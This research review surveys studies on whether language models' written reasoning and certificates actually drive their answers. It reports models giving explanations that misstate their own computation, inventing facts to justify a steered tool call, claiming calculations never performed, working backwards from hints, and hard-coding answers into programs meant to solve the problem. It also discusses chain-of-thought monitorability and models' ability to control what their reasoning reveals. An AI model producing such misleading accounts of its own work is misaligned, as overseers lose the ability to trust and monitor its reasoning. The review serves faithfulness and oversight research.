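| Model | When2Call: tool to no tool | When2Call: no tool to tool | BFCL: tool to no tool | BFCL: no tool to tool |
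|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

Adding a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none of the decisions, so general disruption does not explain these results.

In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When it is steered towards using a tool, its reasoning identifies the same problem but justifies using the tool anyway, and it sets the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts, values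 or intentions, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether some of the visible reasoning is just a performance. Steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first, and more than twice as many on When2Call. If the model had already made its decision and the reasoning had no effect on it, steering should work about as well without the reasoning. Some of the effect probably passes through the text, where a small initial change can develop into an argument. But a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on, which could produce the same difference.

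### A decision that forms during the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a case in which the decision could hardly be read in advance. In their task, an assistant follows a conversation between several people and decides whether to speak (for example, to correct a mistake) or stay silent. They used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought.

Before the model began reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A simple classifier using only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little predictive information. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent also trained a copy of the model to print its decision immediately. In that copy, a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997.

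Training the model to answer immediately therefore made its decision readable immediately, while the original model seems to reach its decision while writing its chain of thought. Writing a chain of thought also changed the original model's decisions. Without one, it spoke in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. With one, this fell to 23.2%, but the model also failed to speak in 57.9% of the cases where it should have.

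The early signal depends partly on the material. These probe results come from short excerpts, but on complete conversations the activations before the reasoning did contain some information about the decision beyond what was in the words. The jump at the end may come from the probe detecting what the model has already written, which by then is usually close to a conclusion.

Mendi and Bent looked separately at the model's stated reason for speaking. They trained a probe to identify the kind of reason from the activations, and examined 89 examples in which the stated reason differed from the one in the dataset. After the reasoning, the probe matched the stated reason in 40% of these cases and the dataset's reason in 20%. Before the reasoning, the figures were 26% and 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. They infer that the model constructs its explanation as it writes. A version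 trained with reinforcement learning for accuracy fits this account less well, because the probe matched its stated reason in 51% of cases and the dataset's in 20% before the reasoning began. The categories are also vague. Two people who labelled the stated reasons independently agreed on only 38% of them.

### A reward for depending on the reasoning

Mendi and Bent also compared two rewards in reinforcement learning. One was 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The other added a bonus of 0.3 to a right decision if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short:

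reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Here "correct" and "dependence" are each 0 or 1. Mendi and Bent call this a faithfulness reward, but it tests only whether the decision depends on the reasoning being complete, not whether the reasoning matches the computation behind the decision.

The bonus made no measurable difference, probably because the dependence test measured the wrong thing. When Mendi and Bent cut the original model's reasoning in half, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced all of the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The model reacts strongly to any disruption of the usual format, so it could earn the bonus without using the content of its reasoning more. The 12.6-point difference between the two figures is a better estimate of how much the content of the first half matters.

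This difference was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points for the three models trained with the plain reward, and 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points for the three trained with the bonus. The average is higher with the bonus, but the plain-reward runs vary too much for three of each to establish an effect. None of the six exceeded the original model's 12.6 points. A developer who rewards a model for depending on its certificate would need to include a comparison with filler in the reward itself, and to do several training runs to see whether it worked.

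### What probes and steering can miss

A probe that predicts the answer from the activations may be detecting something other than the answer that correlates with it. When Cox and colleagues used the model's output step to translate their probe directions into words, the directions for anachronisms gave words such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". The activations may therefore represent how odd the sentence is before the model has decided on an answer. Cox and colleagues accept that the probes find general concepts like this, but argue that such a concept amounts to an answer when it is enough to determine one. Similarly, some When2Call questions come with no tools, so a probe could predict "no tool" from the empty list.

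A probe as simple as the one that Cox and colleagues used is unlikely to be doing the task itself, since subtracting two averages leaves little room for computation. More flexible probes need more controls, and Mendi and Bent used several:

- They trained a classifier on the text alone, to see how much of the answer was already obvious from the question.
- They trained probes on shuffled labels. With five kinds of reason to choose from, these scored 29%, although pure guessing would give 20%.
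- They chose the best layer using only training data. Trying every layer on the test questions and reporting the highest score makes a probe look better than it is.
- They used AUC instead of accuracy, because the assistant should speak in only 13% of cases and a probe that always predicted silence would be right 87% of the time.

A model may work out a fact and store it in its activations without using it to produce its answer. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a tiny model of 3 million parameters on a number game in which the player does arithmetic with six given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, the model might try 6 × 75 = 450, fail to reach 425 from there, go back, and then write 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425. It ends with the expression (10 × 50) − 75. This expression is a witness, and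 a program can check both it and every step before it.

Probes predicted whether the final expression would be right, better than chance near the start of the search and with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end. But steering towards "correct" gave no consistent gain, even though Nwadike and colleagues tried different layers, positions and strengths, and also optimised a direction specifically to make right answers more likely. In one of the best results on 256 problems, steering corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 3 right ones. Another setting corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

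This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. A direction that distinguishes promising searches from hopeless ones may not contain the numbers needed to make a hopeless one succeed. Conversely, a successful steering experiment shows that a certain change to the activations is enough to change the answer, but the model may normally reach its answers in another way.

### A test for models that must write certificates

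Nwadike and colleagues' model is close to the case of interest because a program can check everything the model writes. But they used steering to try to make it right more often. To find out whether requiring a certificate changes how a model answers, researchers would need to steer the model between particular answers and compare it with a model without that requirement.

Logical formulas suit this well. The model would read a formula and print the value of A in some satisfying assignment, followed by the complete assignment as a certificate. For the formula "(A or B) and ((not A) or (not B))", either value of A is correct, since A can be true with B false, or false with B true. Researchers could therefore steer the model from one correct answer to another, which is impossible with greatest common divisors. They would train two copies of the same model, rewarding one whenever its value of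 A was correct and the other only if its full assignment also passed the check. Larger formulas, including many that allow only one value of A, would make the task hard enough to be worth learning.

The experiment would then have three parts:

1. Train probes to read the values of A and B at the end of the formula, before either model prints anything, and compare them with a classifier that sees only the text. If B is readable only in the model that must write certificates, the requirement has changed what that model computes in advance.
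2. Steer the value of B at that point, switch the steering off before the model prints anything, and see whether the answer for A changes to fit. If it does, the answer depends on the contents of a certificate that the model has not yet written. If only the certificate changes, the two probably come from separate channels.
3. Repeat the steering in the model that gives only A. If A responds to B there too, that model was already finding whole assignments, as NeuroSAT does, and the requirement only taught the other model to print them.

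The checker would make the results easier to interpret than those for free text, because researchers could count the clauses that the printed assignment violates instead of asking a language model whether a premise is false. They would still need random directions for comparison and several training runs of each kind.

The formulas would also have to be hard enough for the model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better performance without written reasoning to lower perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Some changes in architecture also improved this performance. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models instead improved a model's ability to control what its chain of thought shows. OpenAI calls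 its measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models improve.

draganover (2026) collects evidence on the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all the leading developers to publish their models' perplexity alongside the length of the tasks they can do without writing. These figures would also help in choosing formulas for this experiment. The number of layers still limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it writes, but a better-pretrained model may make more use of those layers. It could find an assignment before printing anything, even if an earlier model had to work through the same formula in writing.

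## The internal circuits that write a proof

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a model computes an answer. It looks for the connected components that produce the answer, called a circuit, and traces what each one passes to the next. Probes can show that a model's activations contain an answer, and steering can show that changing the activations changes the output, but neither shows how the model computed the answer.

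Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, analysed the language model Mistral-7B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, as they wrote short logical proofs. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A and D are true and B is false, and asks whether C is true.

The correct output is "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." This trace ends in an answer, and a program can check each step against the rules and facts. If the facts don't establish C, the correct value is "undetermined". The models had no special training for this task, only a few solved examples in the prompt. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral-7B about 70%. Gemma-2-27B also handled problems with "and", but the paper reports its accuracy as 86% in one place and nearly perfect in another.

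The proof has to be as short as possible, which makes its first token the hardest. Before it writes anything, the model must find the rule that concerns C, look up the facts about A and B, and recognise that A is the one that establishes C, so that it can begin with "A". On the "or" problems, every wrong proof began with a wrong first token, such as "B", so the errors arose before the writing started. Hong and colleagues examined the models at this point.

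### Swapping the question

Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much information it collects from earlier positions. To find the heads that matter, Hong and colleagues used causal mediation analysis. An input affects the output along many paths inside the model. The part of the effect that passes through a given component, the mediator, is its indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. For the problem above, the method works like this:

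1. Run the model on the normal prompt, which asks about C. The proof should start with A.
2. Change only the question, so that it asks about E. The proof should now start with D. Record the output of every head on this swapped prompt.
3. Run the normal prompt again, but replace one head's output with the recorded one and let the later layers compute from it.
4. Measure how far the model has moved from A towards D.

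The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If Δ is the logit of D minus the logit of A, averaged over many problems, then

score = (Δ patched − Δ normal) / (Δ swapped − Δ normal).

Suppose Δ is −4 on the normal prompt and 4 on the swapped one, and patching a head raises it from −4 to −1. The score is 3/8, so this head accounts for a good part of the change. A score near 0 means the head hardly matters for this choice.

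Only a few heads had high scores. Most of the MLPs, the components that process information within a single position, scored below 0.1. Hong and colleagues selected 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B and tested whether these were sufficient. They ran the normal prompt with every other head frozen at its value from the swapped prompt, so only the 13 could respond to the real question. The model's preference for A over D was 94% as strong as in an untouched run. With all the heads frozen, it preferred D as strongly as it normally preferred A, a result of −100%. They never froze the MLPs, so the test shows that the 13 heads can move the necessary information around, but it doesn't show that they do all the computing.

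### Four groups of heads

The 13 heads fall into four groups, listed roughly in the order they act through the layers. The attention figures are for one head in each group and exclude attention to the solved examples. The last column gives the sufficiency test result when that group is also frozen.

| Group | Example | What the head attends to | Share of attention | Test without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
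| Find the rule | Layer 19, head 11 | From the C in the question, to the C that ends "A or B implies C" | Over 85% | −97% |
| Move it | Layer 23, head 6 | From the colon before the proof, back to the C in the question | About 50% | −40% |
| Process the facts | Layer 26, head 12 | From the colon, to the sentence "A is true" | About 60% | 17% |
| Decide | Layer 30, head 9 | From the colon, to the correct variable, A | About 80% | −111% |

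The second group's attention is fairly focused even at 50%, since the next most attended position gets about a fifth as much. Mistral-7B has similar groups. One of its heads puts 93% of its attention on the last variable of the correct rule, and its whole circuit recovers 98% of the normal preference.

High attention doesn't prove that a head does what its name suggests, so Hong and colleagues also changed other parts of the prompt. When they swapped the two rules, the correct proof stayed the same, but a head that looks for the right rule should now look elsewhere. They patched only the activations that heads use to recognise what is at each position in the rules. This misled the model most through the rule-finding heads. They also made A false and B true, which changes the correct first token from A to B. Patching the facts had its strongest effects mainly through the fact-processing heads.

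The circuit does little until the model reaches the question. The evidence suggests that the models look up what they need at that point, rather than working out C and E while reading the rules and facts. The larger Gemma model has the same four groups, but some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. It also has heads that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule.

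### The proof's first token and its last

The models have already selected the rule and the fact when they write the first token, which counts against the idea that they work out the problem by writing the proof. The same internal work could also supply the final truth value, so these results favour a common source for the proof and the answer. When Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B write the rule, however, they use their rule-finding and decision heads again to look it up, so the models don't simply copy out a finished plan.

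It is unclear whether the model works out the final "True" before writing the proof or from the proof itself. To pick A over B, the model must already have used the fact that A is true, which is enough to make C true. But it could pick A without taking the last step to C, and then work out C from the proof it has written. Swapping the question doesn't settle this, because C and E are both true in this example, so the swap changes the proof but not the answer.

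Changing "or" to "and" would be more informative. With A true and B false, the proof should then start with "B is false" and end with "undetermined". Hong and colleagues made this change in Gemma-2-27B to find the heads that read the operator, but they measured only its effect on the first token. Researchers could patch the same heads, force the model to write the original proof, and see whether it still ends with "True". If it ended with "undetermined", the answer would come from something other than the written proof.

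### The same kind of reasoning without a proof

None of these models had to satisfy a checker in training, so their circuits must come from ordinary training on text. The proof format may only reveal steps that the models would take anyway. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its four models, two from the Qwen3 family, one Llama and one Mistral, had to give a truth value immediately. One prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and ends with "C is", so the correct next word is "True".

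The problems covered 11 rules of logic and needed either one or two steps. Working one layer at a time, Chen and colleagues erased the information about each part of the prompt in turn by replacing its activations with an average. Erasing the facts did the most damage in early layers, erasing the logical expression in middle layers, and erasing the question in late ones. To test whether this order just reflected the order of the prompt, they repeated the experiment with the expression before the facts. The stages came closer together but stayed in the same order.

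Chen and colleagues also identified three kinds of head: some mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, some gather information at the end of each part, and some go back to fetch the truth values. In Qwen3-14B, disabling the top heads of all three kinds cut accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0% at the largest setting, while disabling heads outside these groups did no harm. The division was less clear in the other model families. Mistral's accuracy fell whichever heads were disabled, and in Llama, disabling any of the three kinds had much the same effect. On harder problems, the models relied more on going back to the facts in late layers. These findings cover only successful reasoning, because the analysis included only problems that a model got right both before and after a fact was changed.

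Models can therefore look up facts and apply rules in an orderly way without having to write a proof, so the proof format is less likely to be responsible for the steps that Hong and colleagues found. But the two studies used different problems and mostly different models, and the heads they identified don't correspond one to one. A direct comparison would give one model the same problems in both formats and test whether disabling the proof-writing heads also impairs its immediate answers.

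### Small models trained to write the proof

Hong and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, using only similar problems and their proofs. These problems required two steps of inference instead of one, and a proof counted as correct only if every token was right. The smallest model to reach 100% accuracy had three layers with three heads each and no MLPs.

This model's computation is much harder to divide into steps. The second layer produces a signal that shows whether the question is about the simple chain, like D implies E, or the one with "and" or "or". When Hong and colleagues subtracted this signal on 500 problems about the simple chain, the model started its proof with the correct token for the other chain. For questions about the simple chain, a probe could read the correct first token from the second layer with over 97% accuracy, and the third layer only has to pass it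 on.

For the other chain, the first two layers produce a partial answer. They favour a true variable if the operator is "or" and a false one if it is "and", but that variable may not belong to the right rule. The third layer finds the two variables at the start of the relevant chain and combines this information with the partial answer. The same few components therefore both process the facts and choose the proof's first token, whereas the larger models had separate heads for finding the rule, processing the facts and deciding.

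A model can therefore learn to write perfect proofs without dividing its internal computation into stages that resemble the proof's steps. Training on proofs isn't necessarily the reason these stages are missing, because a three-layer model has hardly any room for four stages in a row.

The small model also provides the paper's only direct evidence about the final truth value. Once the proof was written, a probe could read the value from the second layer with 100% accuracy. But by then the text contained all the steps leading to the value, so the result fits equally well whether the model derived it from the written proof or had computed it beforehand.

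### Searching backwards, writing forwards

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives a more complete account of a small model. The transformer has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. It reads the branches of a 16-node tree in random order, along with a goal at the end of some branch, and prints the path from the root to the goal. The path is a witness, as in the mazes, and the model got it right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

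Suppose node 1 is the root and branches to 2 and 3, node 2 branches to 4 and 5, and node 5 branches to 8 and 9. The goal is 9. The correct output is 1, 2, 5, 9, which looks like the record of a search that started at the root. The model searches in the other direction:

- The first layer joins up the two ends of each branch and copies the goal, 9, to the current position.
- The second layer finds the node above 9, which is 5.
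- The third layer finds the node above 5, which is 2.
- The fourth layer finds the node above 2, which is 1, where the path currently stands.

The next node on the path must therefore be 2. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only finds that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the model performed nearly as well as before.

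Five steps is also the furthest this model can climb in a single pass, because the first layer prepares the input and each of the others climbs one level. For longer paths, it starts from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths at positions such as commas, and joins them in later layers. When that isn't enough, it favours branches that lead to further branches, which is often right when the goal is far away. These findings apply to inputs that list the branches from the bottom of the tree upwards, the only order that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed in detail.

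The path is closely connected here to the search that found it, but the text doesn't show which direction the search ran. A reader who took the path as a description of the method would be wrong about how the model chose each step, even though the model does use the tree's branches to choose its steps.

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi et al., 2023) examines a model whose whole output is a certificate. The model receives a logical formula with up to five variables and generates values that satisfy it, succeeding on 93% of new formulas. Its encoder processes the formula in six layers, and its decoder generates the values. The paper tests what the decoder would generate if the encoder stopped early, by giving it the output of an earlier encoder layer.

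The first two layers did no better than chance. The third often treated each variable separately. For example, when a formula required exactly one of "not D" and "not A" to hold, it set both variables to false because both appear with a "not", which makes the formula fail. The fourth layer corrected D to true. On formulas made of two such parts, the third layer gave a separate solution of this kind for at least one part in 87% of cases. In about 20% of cases, a late layer removed unneeded values from an assignment.

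NeuroSAT also builds up an assignment in its activations, although it wasn't trained to produce one. This model must print its assignment, and it does much of the work before printing the first value. But the method doesn't show which components make the corrections. The early layers may also contain better solutions than the decoder can read, because the decoder was trained to read only the last layer.

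### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest known mismatch between a model's written steps and its internal ones comes from simple addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that is built from features instead. Most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. An attribution graph shows which features were active for one prompt and how strongly each contributed to other features and to the output.

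For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other handles the last digits, where the model has in effect memorised that 6 and 9 give a 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced the answer in that conversation, in case the model had used a different method, and found the same features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own way of calculating.

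A program would accept every line of that explanation as a valid trace of a correct sum, but the graph shows a different calculation. We would expect this if the channels were separate, at least for the part of the calculation that the graph captures. The last-digit feature also causally affects the model's output. In a citation to volume 36 of a journal, the model uses this feature to work out that the year is 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998.

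The example is a limited guide to certificates. The model gave its answer before explaining it, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Nobody had trained the model to make the two agree, and no program checked either. A model that had to write the carrying steps first might well use them. On another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step that the model wrote down, the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

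### Judging a step from its graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried using attribution graphs on a larger scale in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They made a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in a chain of thought, and summarised it in numbers such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the step was right. The table gives its AUC for detecting wrong steps.

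| Kind of step | Classifier on graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The other methods used either the model's activations or its confidence in its output, and simple probes on the activations scored no higher than 0.56. The signs of an error differed from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on school maths, although one trained on all three tasks did about as well on school maths as one trained only on that task.

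Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct a mistake. The model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and ended with 105. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched it off, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. The final answer changed along with the written step, as it would if the model were using its steps to calculate. But this is one example, and the researchers changed the step by switching off a feature that helped cause it, so they did not test the text's influence separately.

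A short program can already check whether an arithmetic step is right without looking inside the model. It is harder to determine whether the model used the step, and the classifier doesn't address this. Every line of the explanation for 36 + 59 is correct, so a perfect classifier would mark them all as correct even if the model hadn't used them. Attribution graphs could help more if researchers traced the final answer back to measure how much of it came from the written steps and how much from the original problem.

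### What these methods have not reached

Circuit tracing is slow and incomplete, even for short texts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic, it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The graphs describe a substitute model, so the researchers check important findings by intervening in the original model.

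The original graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moves between positions but not why a head attends to a particular position. That would be a serious gap for the logic problems, where most of what Hong and colleagues found consists of heads selecting which positions to attend to. A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online papers on interpretability, adds this selection to the graphs. Hong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues leave the opposite gap, explaining a good deal about attention but little about what the MLPs compute.

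There seems to be no published circuit analysis of a model writing a full-length Lean proof. Researchers have steered Lean provers, but steering doesn't show which components determine a proof's steps. A full-length proof can take hundreds or thousands of tokens, each generated in a separate pass through the model, whereas the circuit in Gemma-2-9B mainly explains the first token of a proof about a dozen words long.

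A small Lean problem would be within reach of the existing methods. Suppose the rule "A or B implies C" is called h and the fact that A is true is called a. Then a complete Lean proof of C is

h (Or.inl a)

"Or.inl" means that the left side of the "or" holds. The English proof starts with the fact and the Lean proof starts with the rule, so in Lean the model could wait until after its first token to choose between A and B. If it used the same heads in both formats but at different positions, it would probably be using one method to write both kinds of proof. If patching the fact-processing heads changed a prediction of C's truth value made before the Lean proof began, but didn't change the proof, the prediction and the proof would have different sources.

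## Making the answer depend on the certificate

Patching and circuit analysis require access to a model's activations. In a simpler test that requires only control over the text, researchers change one step of the written justification, let the model finish, and check whether the answer changes as the new step implies. Developers can also build systems in which the answer has to come from the certificate.

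### Changing one step

Lanham and colleagues used early versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. But the answer may change only because the edit disrupted the model's computation, so in later designs researchers also predict what the new answer should be.

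Suppose researchers take Euclid's trace for 240 and 46 and change its second line to 46 = 4 × 10 + 5. A model that uses its trace should next divide 10 by 5, find no remainder and answer 5 instead of 2. But if the original last line is still there, the model could copy the 2 from it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by deleting every step after the corrupted one. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the other steps unchanged and requires the edit to change only one proposition without revealing the expected answer.

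*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with patching on the same problems. Each problem lists facts about invented names and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six of these facts. For example, if Zarn's teacher is Molp and Molp's neighbour is Grunkum, then the neighbour of Zarn's teacher is Grunkum. The model writes down each name as it goes. In a text edit, the researchers replace "Molp" in the model's written steps with "Dask", another name whose neighbour is listed, so they know what the new answer should be. In a patch, they leave the text as "Molp" but replace the activations there with those from a run in which the model wrote "Dask".

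Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer after 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches, but after only 11.3% of patches at a random position. The gap between text edits and patches was 20 points on two-step problems and 7 points on six-step ones. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patches worked 68% of the time on two-step problems and 30% of the time on six-step ones.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on a step. Some of the gap between text edits and patching may instead come from patching's limits. A patch in one layer leaves the original name readable in earlier layers, and even patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers. By both measures, Qwen3-4B used most of the steps it wrote, in a task where each step is a lookup that the next one needs.

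### When the answer stays the same

If the model still answers 2 after the edit to Euclid's trace, it may have ignored the edited line, or it may have read it closely enough to notice that 4 × 10 + 5 is 45 and correct the mistake. The answer alone doesn't show which happened.

Certificates make this ambiguity hard to avoid. If the checker is sound, any edit that implies a wrong answer introduces an error that a careful model could catch. Researchers can avoid this, as in steering experiments, by using questions with several right answers and replacing one valid certificate with another.

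Studies also classify the same behaviour differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that follow the planted error, correct it, or carry on as if it weren't there. If the edit changes a 3 to a 7 and the model goes on calculating with 3, without comment, this counts as a correction. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, count a silent change of course as a failure. They had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, each piece leading to a particular wrong answer, and inserted it at the start of the reasoning of twelve open models. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions:

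- its text never switches to a different conclusion without identifying the flaw that justifies the switch;
- the conclusion of its reasoning, or its answer, differs from the one it gave without the insertion.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on the first condition, and most often in mathematics and code. A model that points out the planted flaw and returns to its original conclusion meets the first condition but fails the second, so the failure rate is not the share of cases in which models ignored the inserted reasoning.

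Capable models often repair damaged reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash found and corrected a planted arithmetic error, while a Mistral model changed its approach without mentioning the error. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99% of answers right whether or not steps were missing. Tests that edit a model's reasoning will likely become harder to interpret as models get better at repairing it.

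### Edited rubrics and code traces

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used structured outputs from which a fixed rule determines the answer, so each edit to the output implies exactly one new answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the score is the sum of the weights of the true ones. In another, it writes a trace of the variables' values in a short Python function, then predicts what the function will return. The other two tasks use a checklist for judging a claim and a query for checking a statement against a table.

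The researchers corrected a model's rubric or trace if it was wrong. If it was right, they introduced an error that changed the implied answer. They tested twelve models, with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models switched off. The table shows how often the Qwen 3 models' answers matched their original rubric or trace, and how often they matched the edited version.

| Qwen 3 model | Grading: own rubric | Grading: edited rubric | Code: own trace | Code: edited trace |
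|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 44% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 4B | 92% | 74% | 48% | 22% |
| 8B | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 14B | 82% | 77% | 54% | 27% |
| 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

The larger models follow an edited rubric about as often as their own, probably because they need the rubric to work out the score. For code, the prompt contains the function and its input, so a model can calculate the result without the trace. As the models grow, their answers agree more often with their own traces, but the largest model follows edited traces least often. A developer who checked only whether answers and traces agree would misjudge which model relies on its trace. Some of the answers that stay the same after an edit may be corrections, because a model that can run the function in its activations can also detect that an edited value is wrong.

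Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the rubric or trace to a program that computes the answer. In most cases this nearly closed the gap between how often answers fit the original structure and how often they fit both the original and the edited one. Since the model only has to copy what it was given, this shows that it can read the edit. The researchers attribute much of the earlier gap to the difficulty of applying the rule, but think the larger models were bypassing the code traces. The table supports the bypassing explanation for code, because the largest model is best at matching its own traces and worst at following edited ones.

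They also trained two models with 8 billion parameters to prefer responses that follow an edit over responses that keep the original answer. On the grading task, the share of cases in which Qwen's answer fitted the rubric both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On the claim-checking task, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and agreement with the model's own checklist rose from 72% to 93%, but the share of cases in which the answer fitted the checklist both before and after an edit went from 31% to 29%. Training a model to make its answers depend on its justifications can therefore make the answers fit the justifications much better without making them more dependent on them.

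*LIFT* (2025) trains for dependence by measuring how much the answer's log-probability falls when a counterfactual statement replaces a step. A fall shows that the step matters to the answer, but the probability could move to an answer that the new step doesn't imply.

### Letting a program compute the answer

Developers can have other software work out the final answer instead of the model. In *PAL* (2022), an early system of this kind, the model writes a short program and an interpreter runs it. For a word problem about tennis balls, the program ends with the line "answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls", and the examples in the model's prompt leave out the final answers. In other systems, the model writes constraints or logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a solution.

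This guarantees that the answer is the program's output, though that answer can still be wrong if the model mistranslates the problem. The model can also solve the problem itself before writing the program. If asked to schedule a meeting, for example, it could work out in its chain of thought that 14:30 suits everyone, and then write a program that prints 14:30.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models on scheduling, logic puzzles and planning. The models were instructed to let the program solve the problem, but in 85% of cases the chain of thought tried out or ruled out solutions anyway, and in 77% it reached a complete answer before the program. These figures rely on labels from another language model, which matched human labels on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

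The models usually had an answer first, but they seldom built it into the program. The table covers the 1,791 programs that ran. Its last column includes only cases where the chain of thought had reached a wrong answer.

| What the program does | Programs | Correct despite a wrong answer in the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the answer from the chain of thought | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Computes an answer, with some decisions already fixed | 88 | 1 of 13 |
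| Searches, but in an order or with a preference that leads to that answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

About 9% of the programs used something from an answer the model had already worked out. Of the 47 programs that simply print the answer, 40 were Python programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for one scheduling task. Checking the output doesn't reveal such programs, because all 26 with a correct answer in the chain of thought passed.

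Independent programs can also repeat the model's mistakes. Of the 84 in the last row, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. The labelling model may have missed some subtle copying. A more ordinary explanation is that the model misread the problem once and based both its chain of thought and its program on that misreading.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this solving by about a quarter. GPT-OSS's printed answers fell from 40 to one or none. But the number of its programs with some decisions fixed rose from 11 to 15 under one warning and fell to 7 under the other.

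Hiding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time and duration with a placeholder such as Person1 or T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. For example, a model might be asked for a program that finds the greatest common divisor of A and B without being told that A is 240 and B is 46. The model did 97% less solving in its chain of thought, with no loss of accuracy. Without the values, the model can't settle on an answer before writing the program, so the answer has to come from running it.

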